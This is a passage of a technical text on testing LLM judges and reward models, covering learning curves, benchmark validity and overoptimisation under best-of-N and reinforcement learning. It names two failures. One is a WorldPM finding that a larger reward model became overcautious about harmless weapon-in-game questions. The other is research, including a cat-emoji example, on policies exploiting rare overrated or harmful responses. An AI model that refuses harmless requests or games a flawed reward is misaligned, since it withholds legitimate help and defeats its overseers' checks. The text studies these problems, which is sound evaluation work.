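Here θ*ⱼ* is the response's underlying quality, β*ₚₖ* is the quality at which a response has an even chance of reaching score *k*, and α*ₚ* is how sharply the prompt separates better responses from worse ones. If α*ₚ* is 2, for example, a response with quality 0.5 above β*ₚₖ* reaches score *k* 73% of the time.

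Choi and colleagues use the fitted model to calculate two main measures of stability. One is how much the spread of quality among responses with the same score varies from prompt to prompt. The other is marginal reliability,

ρ = variance of the estimated qualities/(that variance + average error variance).

They treat up to 10% variation between prompts and a ρ of at least 0.7 as acceptable. None of the seven models they tested met both standards on every quality it judged. More detailed instructions generally made a judge less sensitive to the wording, and replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one generally raised ρ.

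The threshold for ρ is harder to defend. Choi and colleagues say that a judge with low ρ "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the responses differ. If a judge's error variance is 0.2 and the variance in estimated quality is 0.8, ρ is 0.80. On more similar responses, where the quality variance is 0.2, ρ is 0.50, although the judge is no less precise. A developer could make a failing judge pass by adding some terrible responses to the test.

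One result from Choi and colleagues fits this objection. When the judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, all seven had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53. It seems more likely that most of the replies were understandable, or that the yes-or-no scale was too coarse, than that all seven models could not judge this.

A high ρ doesn't guarantee correctness either. On images, the judges' ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with people's. This can happen because the estimate of θ uses only the judge's own scores. If the judge makes the same mistake under all four prompts, the mistake becomes part of the estimate of the response's quality. Choi and colleagues compare judges with people in a second stage, and conclude that the image judges may have been assessing something different from what people assess.

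### Using stability tests

Stability tests detect noise well and, when combined, help identify its source. If verdicts change between identical runs, repeating the judging will help. If they change mainly when the answers swap places, the developer should run both orders. If they change with the prompt's wording, the developer should average over several prompts or write clearer instructions. Each remedy still needs testing against gold labels.

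A pilot can also show how many repeats are worth running. If a judge's score for an item varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, averaging nine runs reduces the standard deviation to 2. The extra runs are worthwhile when individual scores matter, such as when deciding whether one response passes.

To estimate the average score on a benchmark, it is usually better to spend a fixed budget on judging more items than on judging the same items repeatedly. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across repeated calls on the same response, its long-run scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across responses, and the developer can afford 400 calls. Judging 400 independent items once each gives a standard error of √((20² + 6²)/400) ≈ 1.0 point. Judging 100 items four times each gives √((20² + 6²/4)/100) ≈ 2.0 points. Neither estimate accounts for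 systematic error.

Repeated tests can also detect drift, which occurs when a provider changes a model without telling its users. Norman and colleagues didn't measure drift, since they collected all their data within five weeks. They warn that their results may not hold for later versions of the same models. A developer can monitor drift by having the model judge a fixed set of items every month with the same prompt and settings. The comparison needs a baseline of repeated runs from the same day. If two runs on one day differ on 20 of 500 items, and a run a month later differs from the first on 40, the judge has probably changed.

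The change could be an improvement. For yes-or-no verdicts, the developer can check by having experts label the 40 items on which the old and new verdicts differ. The other 460 items got the same verdict in both runs, so they can't affect which run was more accurate. The developer would still need labels for them to measure how accurate either run was.

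## Reading a learning curve for the error that remains

A developer can estimate a reward model's limit error by training it on larger and larger sets of comparisons and measuring its error on gold labels each time. The plot of error against the number of comparisons is called a learning curve. If it levels off well above zero, more data of the same kind won't help much. But most curves end while they are still falling, so the developer has to estimate where they would level off.

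### Producing the curve

The held-out gold labels should stay fixed, because otherwise a fall in error might only mean that the test got easier. The developer shuffles the training comparisons and trains separate models on the first 1,000, the first 4,000, the first 16,000 and so on. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so the error changes because of the added data rather than a different selection.

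The developer then repeats the whole process with several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the shuffle and the starting weights of the layer that produces the score. Averaging the error across seeds gives a smoother curve. Beside the error, the developer should plot the share of test items on which evaluators trained with two different seeds give different verdicts, which measures stability.

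If the largest subset is the whole dataset, runs with different seeds all train on the same comparisons, so they agree more than they would with fresh data. It is safer to measure disagreement only on runs that use half the dataset or less. The developer should also tune the training settings separately at each size, using ordinary preference labels set aside for this, because settings that work well for 64,000 comparisons may work badly for 1,000.

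### Fitting a limit error

A common formula for the curve is

error(*n*) = *L* + *a*·*n*^(−*b*),

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *L* is the limit error, *a* is the scale of the error that more data can remove, and *b* is how quickly it disappears.

Suppose the error is 30% with 1,000 comparisons, 22.5% with 4,000, 18.75% with 16,000 and 16.9% with 64,000. It falls by 7.5 points, then 3.75, then about 1.9, so each fourfold increase in data removes half as much error as the one before. If this continues, the remaining falls will add up to about another 1.9 points, leaving 15%. These errors fit the formula 0.15 + 4.74/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. More generally, if each fall is *r* times the previous one, the remaining falls add up to the latest fall times *r*/(1 − *r*).

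The last two columns below assume that every seed is wrong on the same 15% of test items and makes independent mistakes on the rest.

| Comparisons | Held-out error | Two seeds disagree | Both seeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 24.7% | 17.6% |
| 4,000 | 22.5% | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| 16,000 | 18.75% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 64,000 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 15.0% |
| Unlimited | 15% | 0% | 15% |

Disagreement between seeds falls to zero while the error stays at 15%, as with repeated votes from one judge. Disagreement would fall in exactly the same way if every seed were right on those 15% of items.

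The share of items that both seeds get wrong is worth calculating because it approaches the limit much faster than the error does. It isn't a reliable estimate of the limit by itself, because seeds can share a mistake that more data would correct. For example, the models that Wang and colleagues trained on forum votes relied heavily on length early in training. They were right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of pairs in which people preferred the shorter one. Other seeds would probably have made the same early mistakes, but accuracy on pairs of the second kind rose steadily with more data.

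### Why a short curve leaves the limit uncertain

Over a short range, a curve with a high limit looks much like a slower curve with no limit at all. The formula 0.74·*n*^(−0.137), which has a limit error of zero, fits the example fairly well:

| Comparisons | Measured error | Curve with a 15% limit | Curve with no limit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 28.6% |
| 4,000 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
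| 16,000 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 19.6% |
| 64,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.2% |
| 256,000 | | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| 1,024,000 | | 15.5% | 11.0% |

With 2,000 test items, each measured error has a standard error of about one percentage point. The curve with a limit of zero misses the measurements by 0.7 to 1.4 points, too little to reject it at the 5% level if the sampling errors in the four measurements are independent (*p* is about 0.08). The data therefore suggest a limit of 15% but don't rule out zero.

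The estimate is also sensitive to the last measurement. If the error at 64,000 comparisons were 16.4% instead of 16.9%, the last three points would give a limit of about 12.5%. If it were 17.4%, the limit would be about 16.6%.

More seeds help only partly, because they average out the randomness in training but not the randomness in which items are in the test. A test with 20,000 items would clearly separate the two curves, and so would training on 256,000 comparisons, where they differ by 2.5 points. If neither is practical, the developer should report a range of limits that fit the data. The developer can also fit the formula without the largest training set and check how well it predicts that point.

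### Finding the cause of a limit

A limit can come from mistakes in the gold labels, biased training data, or a model that is too small. The developer can change one of these at a time and look for a fall in error:

| Cause of the limit | Correct the gold labels | Get expert labels for the same training pairs | Train a larger model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the gold labels | Error falls | Little change | Little change |
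| Biased training data | Little change | Error falls | Little change |
| Model too small | Little change | Little change | Error falls |

In practice several causes may contribute, so more than one change may help.

Experts can check the gold labels by applying the blind recheck described earlier to the items that every seed gets wrong. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong and these mistakes are independent of the evaluator's, then by the earlier formula, a measured limit of 15% means a true error of 11.1%. Label mistakes would then explain about four points of the limit, leaving about eleven for the developer to explain.

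Discarding disputed items also lowers the limit, but for a less useful reason. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected several annotators' preferences for each pair of responses, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Weighted kappa between annotators was only 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs on which even these differed widely. Also dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Some of this increase was inevitable, because they selected the annotations for being similar. An evaluator would probably make fewer errors on the filtered pairs, but the developer would learn nothing about its errors on the discarded ones.

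Random mistakes in the training labels, such as labellers clicking the wrong button, mostly slow learning down. If a random 10% of the labels are reversed, a reward model needs about 1/(1 − 0.2)² ≈ 1.6 times as many comparisons to order a close pair equally reliably. The curve should therefore still be falling as comparisons are added. If it has flattened, the more likely cause is a mistake that most labellers share, or a kind of response missing from the training data.

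Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which the choice of training data made a large difference. Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60% on Chat-Hard, a set of difficult comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark, after training on any of three popular preference datasets, but above 80% after training on a fourth, HelpSteer2. Because the same model passed 80% on the same test, neither its size nor the quality of the test labels explains the lower scores. Wang and colleagues attribute them to noisy training labels, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't distinguish random mistakes from bias or poor coverage.

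A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can hide the problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *RM-R1* that in about 30% of a widely used dataset, every rejected response contained a formatting marker that no accepted response had. A reward model could learn to detect the marker and score almost perfectly on a random held-out sample of these pairs. They removed these pairs before training.

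The developer can test whether the model is too small by training a bigger one on the same comparisons. If error falls, size helps, but a bigger language model has usually also learned more before this training, so the smaller one may have lacked either capacity or knowledge. The distinction may not matter to a developer deciding what to buy.

### WorldPM: up to 15 million comparisons

The forum-vote training by Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, produced one of the longest public learning curves for reward models. The table breaks down the results of their WorldPM project by model size on 12 test sets, none of which came from the forum:

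| Test sets | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets) | Loss fell | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Checkable answers (6 sets) | No improvement on any | Fell slightly on 2, rose on some harder ones | Fell on all 6 |
| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The planted flaws were factual errors, irrelevant answers and other faults in otherwise well-written responses. Accuracy eventually reached about 90% on two of these sets. This is encouraging because a reward model might be expected to overrate such responses.

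The checkable answers covered coding, mathematics, science and following instructions. All three models had the same training data and tests, so the smaller models' failure to improve is good evidence that their size limited their performance. On graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's loss rose with more data.

However, larger models weren't better at everything. On a test of harmlessness, more data lowered the 1.5B model's loss but raised the 72B model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model became too cautious about harmless questions that look dangerous, such as those about weapons in games.

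Wang and colleagues describe the falling losses as power laws. In its simplest form, a power law has no limit term, so extending it indefinitely would predict a loss of zero. But a curve that looks like a power law up to 15 million pairs could still level off later. They also report no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of each fluctuation is due to chance.

### Falling loss and rising accuracy

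WorldPM's main curves show Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on the size of the gap between two scores as well as on which score is higher. Suppose a reward model picks the better response in 80% of pairs and always scores the two responses 4 points apart. Its average loss is 0.82. If the gaps shrink to 1.39, the loss falls to 0.50, although the model still makes the same choices.

Accuracy can also rise while loss gets worse. A model that ranks 85% of pairs correctly, with score gaps of 4, has a loss of 0.62. It is still better for best-of-N selection than the 80% model with a loss of 0.50, because selection uses only the order of the scores.

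Subjective tests also leave little room for loss to fall. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If people prefer one response 70% of the time, even a model that predicts this perfectly has an average loss of 0.61. On a test where one response is always correct, the loss can fall from 0.69 to nearly zero. A flat curve on subjective preferences might therefore mean that the model had little left to learn about them, and it could still be improving elsewhere.

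### Whether style explains the flat curves

Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the curves were flat because their models gave less weight to style as they trained, and so increasingly disagreed with people and AI judges who still rewarded long, heavily formatted answers. On forum pairs held out from training, the models' choices did become less closely related to length and formatting as data and model size grew.

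To test whether style alone was hiding the reward model's progress, they predicted each subjective label from the difference in the model's scores plus differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. If it was, the loss should have fallen with more training data once the prediction allowed for style.

The results support only part of the explanation. On tests labelled by the public or by GPT-4, allowing for style made more difference as training went on. It also revealed an advantage for the 72B model over the 7B model on two of the three tests. But more training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. On HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled, allowing for style made almost no difference, and that curve was flat too. Style therefore can't be the main reason for all three flat curves.

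The method also rescaled the score gaps to fit the labels, so badly scaled scores can't be the whole explanation either. Wang and colleagues suspect that other preferences, such as cultural or emotional ones, conflict with the forum's. They may be right, but the idea is hard to test until someone specifies those preferences and measures them.

Some of the remaining error probably comes from noise in the test labels. In one example from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, a voter preferred an invalid proof of a false mathematical statement. The reward model scored the correct answer higher, which counted as an error. Wang and colleagues chose this example themselves, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

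Training data also seems to matter. A 7B model trained on 800,000 forum pairs agreed with 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes, while one trained on about as many pairs from a collection called RLHFlow agreed with 65.5%. The forum-trained model therefore scored at least 2.7 points below what the voters' inconsistency allows.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing forum pairs on which another reward model disagreed with the votes. With 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, this raised accuracy on checkable answers from 62.1% to 64.1%. Training only on the rejected pairs gave an accuracy of about 35%, well below chance. They conclude that the rejected votes express real preferences rather than noise. But the filter had selected votes that disagreed with the other reward model, so training on them would teach a model to disagree with it even if the votes had been random.

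Training on forum data first still helped models learn other preferences. Among 7B models later trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning tasks from 88.0% to 96.4%. With RLHFlow's 800,000 comparisons, accuracy rose only from 95.9% to 96.8%. This looks more like faster learning than a reduction in the error that would remain with unlimited data, although the two datasets differ in more than size.

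### Judges by model generation

Similarly, in tests by Norman and colleagues, newer LLM judges did much better than older ones on JudgeBench's correctness labels but only slightly better on MT-Bench's preference labels.

| Judge | Released | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
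| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The error rate on JudgeBench fell from 33.3% with GPT-4o to 4.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, it fell only from 16.8% to 15.2%. Anyone who looked only at MT-Bench might conclude that judges had almost stopped improving.

The most likely explanation is that disagreement among the MT-Bench raters limits how high a judge can score, since GPT-4 had already matched their agreement with each other in 2023. Newer judges may also have preferences that differ from people's, and kappa can't distinguish this from inconsistent labels.

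The table isn't a learning curve, because nothing measurable increases by a known amount from one row to the next. The models differ in size, training data, training methods and, in the last row, developer. Some may also have seen benchmark questions during training. Release date is a poor measure of scale, since GPT-5.4-mini came out in the same month as GPT-5.4 and had a kappa of only 0.37 on JudgeBench. The results therefore can't be used to fit *L*, *a* and *b* meaningfully or to predict the next model's error.

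Norman and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning but did not restrict reasoning in GPT-oss 120B, an older open-weight model from the same company. The older model did better on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.69. Some of the apparent difference between generations may therefore come from how much the models could reason before answering.

### Model size and reasoning in RM-R1

RM-R1 is a family of generative reward models that reason in writing before choosing between two responses. They first solve the problem themselves if it is mathematics or coding, and write and weigh their own criteria if it is chat. Chen and colleagues trained versions at three sizes, starting either from ordinary Qwen models or from Qwen models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table gives 100% minus the average score on three benchmarks.

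| Starting model | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen | 26.1% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 30.8% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Larger models did better in both cases. Each size is roughly double the last, and if we treat the sizes as equally spaced, the earlier shortcut gives a limit of about 18% for the models with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For the ordinary models it gives −4%, which is impossible, so three sizes aren't enough to estimate a limit.

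Chen and colleagues are more confident. They fitted a straight line to the relative improvement from training at the three ordinary Qwen sizes, extended it to 3B and 72B, and wrote that the results "strongly support a scaling law". A straight line can fit three points fairly well by chance, and relative improvement can keep growing even if the error is close to a limit. In their own comparison of older reward models, size didn't always help. Skywork's 8B model averaged 77.5% and its 27B model 73.8%, although the two came from different base models.

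More data made less difference than model size. Chen and colleagues trained a 32B model to give verdicts without reasoning, on about 9,000 comparisons and then on the full set of about 72,000. Its average error fell only from 23.4% to 22.6%. Error fell by 2.1 points on RewardBench and 0.6 on RM-Bench, but rose by 1.0 on RMB, where GPT-4 supplied most of the labels. A developer should therefore plot a separate curve for each test, since the average can stay flat while error falls on one test and rises on another.

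With reasoning, the average error was 20.8% after training on the 9,000 comparisons, lower than the model without reasoning achieved on the full set. It fell to 18.8% on the full set, but Chen and colleagues also added reinforcement learning there, so the improvement isn't due only to the extra data.

They also varied how much a 14B model could write before its verdict, from 512 to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Average performance improved with longer limits. But they trained a separate model for each limit, so the results mix the benefit of thinking longer about a comparison with the benefit of having practised at that length. To separate the two, a developer could take one trained model, vary only its limit when judging, and measure its error on the same gold labels.

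## Testing correctness when outputs are selected for high scores

An evaluator that is right about 99.9% of ordinary outputs can still be wrong about most of the outputs a developer uses. Learning curves show average error on ordinary responses, whereas best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favour responses with unusually high scores. A response can score that high because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and rare overestimates matter more as selection gets stronger.

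### How best-of-N finds rare mistakes

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is wrong yet scores above every correct one. Best-of-N returns such a response whenever the N samples include at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 1% at N = 10, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000.

Selecting the highest-scoring of N responses can raise or lower accuracy, depending on N. Suppose 20% of responses are correct, 0.1% are wrong but score above every correct one, and the other 79.9% are wrong and score below every correct one. Best-of-N then returns a correct response if the N responses include at least one correct response and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

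| N | Returns an overrated wrong response | Returns a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 88.4% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |

The share of correct responses peaks around N = 25 and then falls, although the average score of the selected response keeps rising. Researchers call this fall overoptimisation.

Expert labels on ordinary outputs would probably not reveal that the evaluator overrates some responses. A random sample of 400 responses has a 67% chance of containing none of the overrated ones, but 400 chosen by best-of-100 would contain about 38.

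The calculation assumes that overrated responses are equally common on every prompt. If they make up 10% of responses on 1% of prompts and never occur elsewhere, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but best-of-1,000 fails on only 1% of prompts. A developer therefore can't work out the failure rate under selection from this average alone.

### Low test error can permit a bad policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a low test error rules out such failures. They measure a policy's loss as regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Test error is the average gap between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of true rewards.

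A sufficiently low test error provably guarantees low regret in the worst case if the test distribution gives every possible response a nonzero probability. An overestimate of any response then adds to the average error.

The error may have to be absurdly low, however. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition, which can be written as

test error < *c* × *p* × *L*,

where *L* is the regret the developer will tolerate, *p* is the probability of the rarest response, and *c* depends on the task but is at most 0.71. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible responses of ten tokens, so *p* can't exceed about 10^−47. No test could measure an error that small, and the paper shows that the condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

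For any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions permit a bad policy. Suppose 0.5% of the test data consists of harmful answers in one unusual style, such as Fluri's example of putting a cat emoji in place of every space. If a reward model overrated these answers by the full range of true rewards but scored everything else perfectly, its average error would be only 0.5% of that range. A policy trained to raise its score from this reward model could then give harmful answers in that style every time.

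Adding examples of one harmful style to the data would help, but it would make other styles rarer. If the permitted error is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles that share no responses, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, so an evaluator could misjudge that whole style and stay within the permitted error. Fluri and colleagues show that when there are enough separate bad policies, no data distribution is safe.

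These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low test error exists, but they don't establish that training is likely to find it. Fluri acknowledges in a summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody has established how many real failures, such as jailbreaks, arise this way.

### KL divergence and what regularisation changes

Developers usually add regularisation, a penalty for moving the policy away from where it started. The most common penalty uses the KL divergence, which appeared earlier as a measure of how badly a Bradley–Terry model fits preferences. Here it measures how far the policy has moved:

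KL = average of ln(*π*(response)/*π*₀(response)),

where *π* is the new policy, *π*₀ is the starting policy, and the average is over responses that the new policy writes. If the policy hasn't changed, KL is 0. If it now writes only responses from a group that used to make up 1% of its output, in the same proportions as before, KL is ln 100, or about 4.6.

For best-of-N, KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. These figures measure how much selection has changed the distribution of outputs, but not whether the outputs are better.

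With a penalty of strength *λ*, the developer maximises the average score minus *λ* × KL. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/*λ*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 0.1% of responses are overrated and the rest have equal scores. If the overrated ones score 2*λ* higher, their share rises to only 0.7%. It rises to 52% if they score 7*λ* higher, and to 96% if they score 10*λ* higher.

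The penalty therefore limits the damage from moderate overestimates but does not correct them. It also discourages good responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

Fluri and colleagues show that, with regularisation, a small enough test error guarantees a policy better than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best for the penalised objective. But a bad policy is still possible at a fixed test error, because a reward model can overrate a very rare response by more than the whole range of true rewards without raising its average error much. If the overestimate is large enough, it outweighs the regularisation penalty.

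They prove a version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, provided every prompt has a bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. Language models probably meet this condition easily, because they give almost every string of text a tiny probability.

### Overoptimisation against a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far true quality rises before it falls. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models with best-of-N or reinforcement learning. As optimisation increased, the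 gold model's score first rose and then fell.

If *d* is the square root of KL, the gold gain from best-of-N closely followed

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the smaller reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). At twice that distance it is back to zero, and beyond that the selected responses are worse than random ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) fitted better.

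Gao and colleagues conclude that simple independent noise in the smaller model's score can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the measured score were the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, selecting for high scores would raise the gold score half as fast as the measured one, but never lower it. Errors concentrated in a few highly rated responses, as in the best-of-N example, could explain the fall.

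Training reward models on more data reduced overoptimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reinforcement learning achieved at a given KL. The penalty acted like stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. A developer who finds that best-of-N is safe up to a KL of 4 therefore can't assume the same limit for reinforcement learning.

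Some methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for the truth. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't seem to prevent overoptimization.

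### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, based on a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability *p*. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they prove that

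average true gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The data term comes from counting responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a prompt. The best of *m* normal draws is roughly *σ*√(2 ln *m*) above average when *m* is large, so even someone who knew the exact order of the relevant responses couldn't do much better than that. The other term limits how sharply a policy can select if it has moved by only *K*.

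With *p* = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 7.1 to 13.3 and its square root by about 37%. The limit therefore rises only from 3.8*σ* to 5.2*σ* with 500 times as much data. With *p* = 0.01, the limit starts lower and rises by 84%.

The policy also has to move far enough to benefit from more data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N up to N = 8,192, where *K* is 8.0. If *K* stays at 8.0 and *p* = 1, the same increase in data raises the limit by only 6%.

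The researchers trained reward models on different amounts of data, *M*, and recorded each one's highest gold gain at any *N*. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln *M* fitted the gains with an *R*² of 0.992, but ln *M* itself did almost as well, at 0.990. The square root fitted significantly better for two larger models trained on noiseless labels. Under either formula, each doubling of the data adds very little to the gain once the dataset is large.

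However, correctness in these experiments means agreement with the large reward model that also supplied the training labels. Some runs added random noise to the labels, but none included a mistake shared by most labellers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

They also chose the best N by looking at the gold scores. A developer who sees only the evaluator's scores won't know which N is best, so the gain may be smaller.

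### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Training can also improve a policy less than expected because the scores are too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses the policy is likely to write for a prompt. Reward variance depends on the gaps between scores, unlike accuracy, which depends only on their order.

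Suppose a policy is equally likely to write responses A, B and C, where A is best and C is worst. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The first orders every pair correctly. The second gets B and C the wrong way round, but its scores have about 1,900 times the variance, so it pushes the policy much more strongly towards A.

Razin and colleagues prove that improving the policy by a given amount takes at least a time proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a 1,000-fold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve true performance arbitrarily slowly, while a very inaccurate one can improve it quickly. For example, a reward model might correctly rank one good response above 99 others but get every other pair wrong. Its accuracy is 2%, yet the policy can learn to write the good response.

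The comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the broader conclusion that variance matters as well as accuracy.

The variance of a reward model's scores depends on what the policy writes, so a reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. The best reward model for training one policy may therefore not be the best for another. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 work as well as more widely spaced scores in the same order.

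High variance isn't evidence that the scores are right. If the reward model overrates a wrong answer by a wide margin, the policy will learn that answer faster.

### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, so it matters whether that score predicts results when the model is used to select responses or train a language model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, designed the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations to predict these results. It contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Each of these prompts has 32 responses from the same language model, so researchers can plot how the share of correct answers changes as the reward model selects from more responses.

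On programming problems, many reward models produced curves that fell as the number of responses grew. Given one correct and one incorrect program, internLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct one 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, although it averaged 60% across all five subjects.

Frick and colleagues also trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the results. Among the best reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench tended to produce language models that users liked less.

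Even this benchmark would probably miss very rare errors. With 32 responses per prompt, an overrated response that occurs once in 1,000 tries would appear for only about 3% of prompts. Frick and colleagues also left out most prompts with more than 90% correct responses, the ones on which rare mistakes would be easiest to notice.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which most items require picking one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on it correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a reward model for that purpose, but the models varied widely in quality, so the correlation would probably be weaker among a few similar candidates.

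The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models led to much worse policies. These reward models were trained from a different base model than the policy, or on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning.

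For each run, Malik and colleagues reported the best saved version of the policy. This makes sense for comparing what each reward model can achieve, but it hides any later decline in the policy's performance caused by overoptimisation. A developer needs gold labels to know which version to keep.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that a judge can select responses poorly even when its scores correlate moderately with reference scores. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the response it scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

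Both sets of scores varied mostly between prompts. If all four responses to a hard prompt are poor, a judge that gives them all low scores raises the overall correlation without helping anyone choose between them. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave equal scores to two-thirds of pairs.

Landesberg's other tests show how easily an overall correlation can mislead. Recalibrating judges' scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on selection. Adding a deliberately bad response for each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

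When there were only two responses to choose from, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 21.1% for scoring them separately. But with four responses and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. A developer should therefore test the evaluator with the format and number of candidates that the system will use.

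Landesberg's reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality, so the percentages measure how well GPT-5 recovers those scores. The argument about variation between prompts doesn't depend on whether the reference scores are correct.

### Labelling the outputs that selection returns

The most direct test is to have experts label the responses that the evaluator selects. For best-of-N, a developer could:

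1. set aside 200 prompts that nobody has used to train or tune the evaluator;
2. have the policy write 1,000 responses to each prompt, and score them all;
3. for each prompt, keep the highest-scoring response from random draws of 1, 10, 100 and all 1,000;
4. shuffle the 800 selected responses and have experts judge whether each is correct, without seeing its score or N;
5. plot the share of correct responses and the average score against N.

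If the share of correct responses falls while the average score rises, the evaluator is being overoptimised. In the earlier example, this test would easily detect the fall between N = 100 and N = 1,000. It could not reliably distinguish N = 10 from N = 100, where the true shares are 88.4% and 90.5%, because each estimate would have a standard error of about 2 points. Finding the N at which the share of correct responses peaks would take more prompts and more values of N.

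The developer should choose N using half the prompts and check the choice on the other half.

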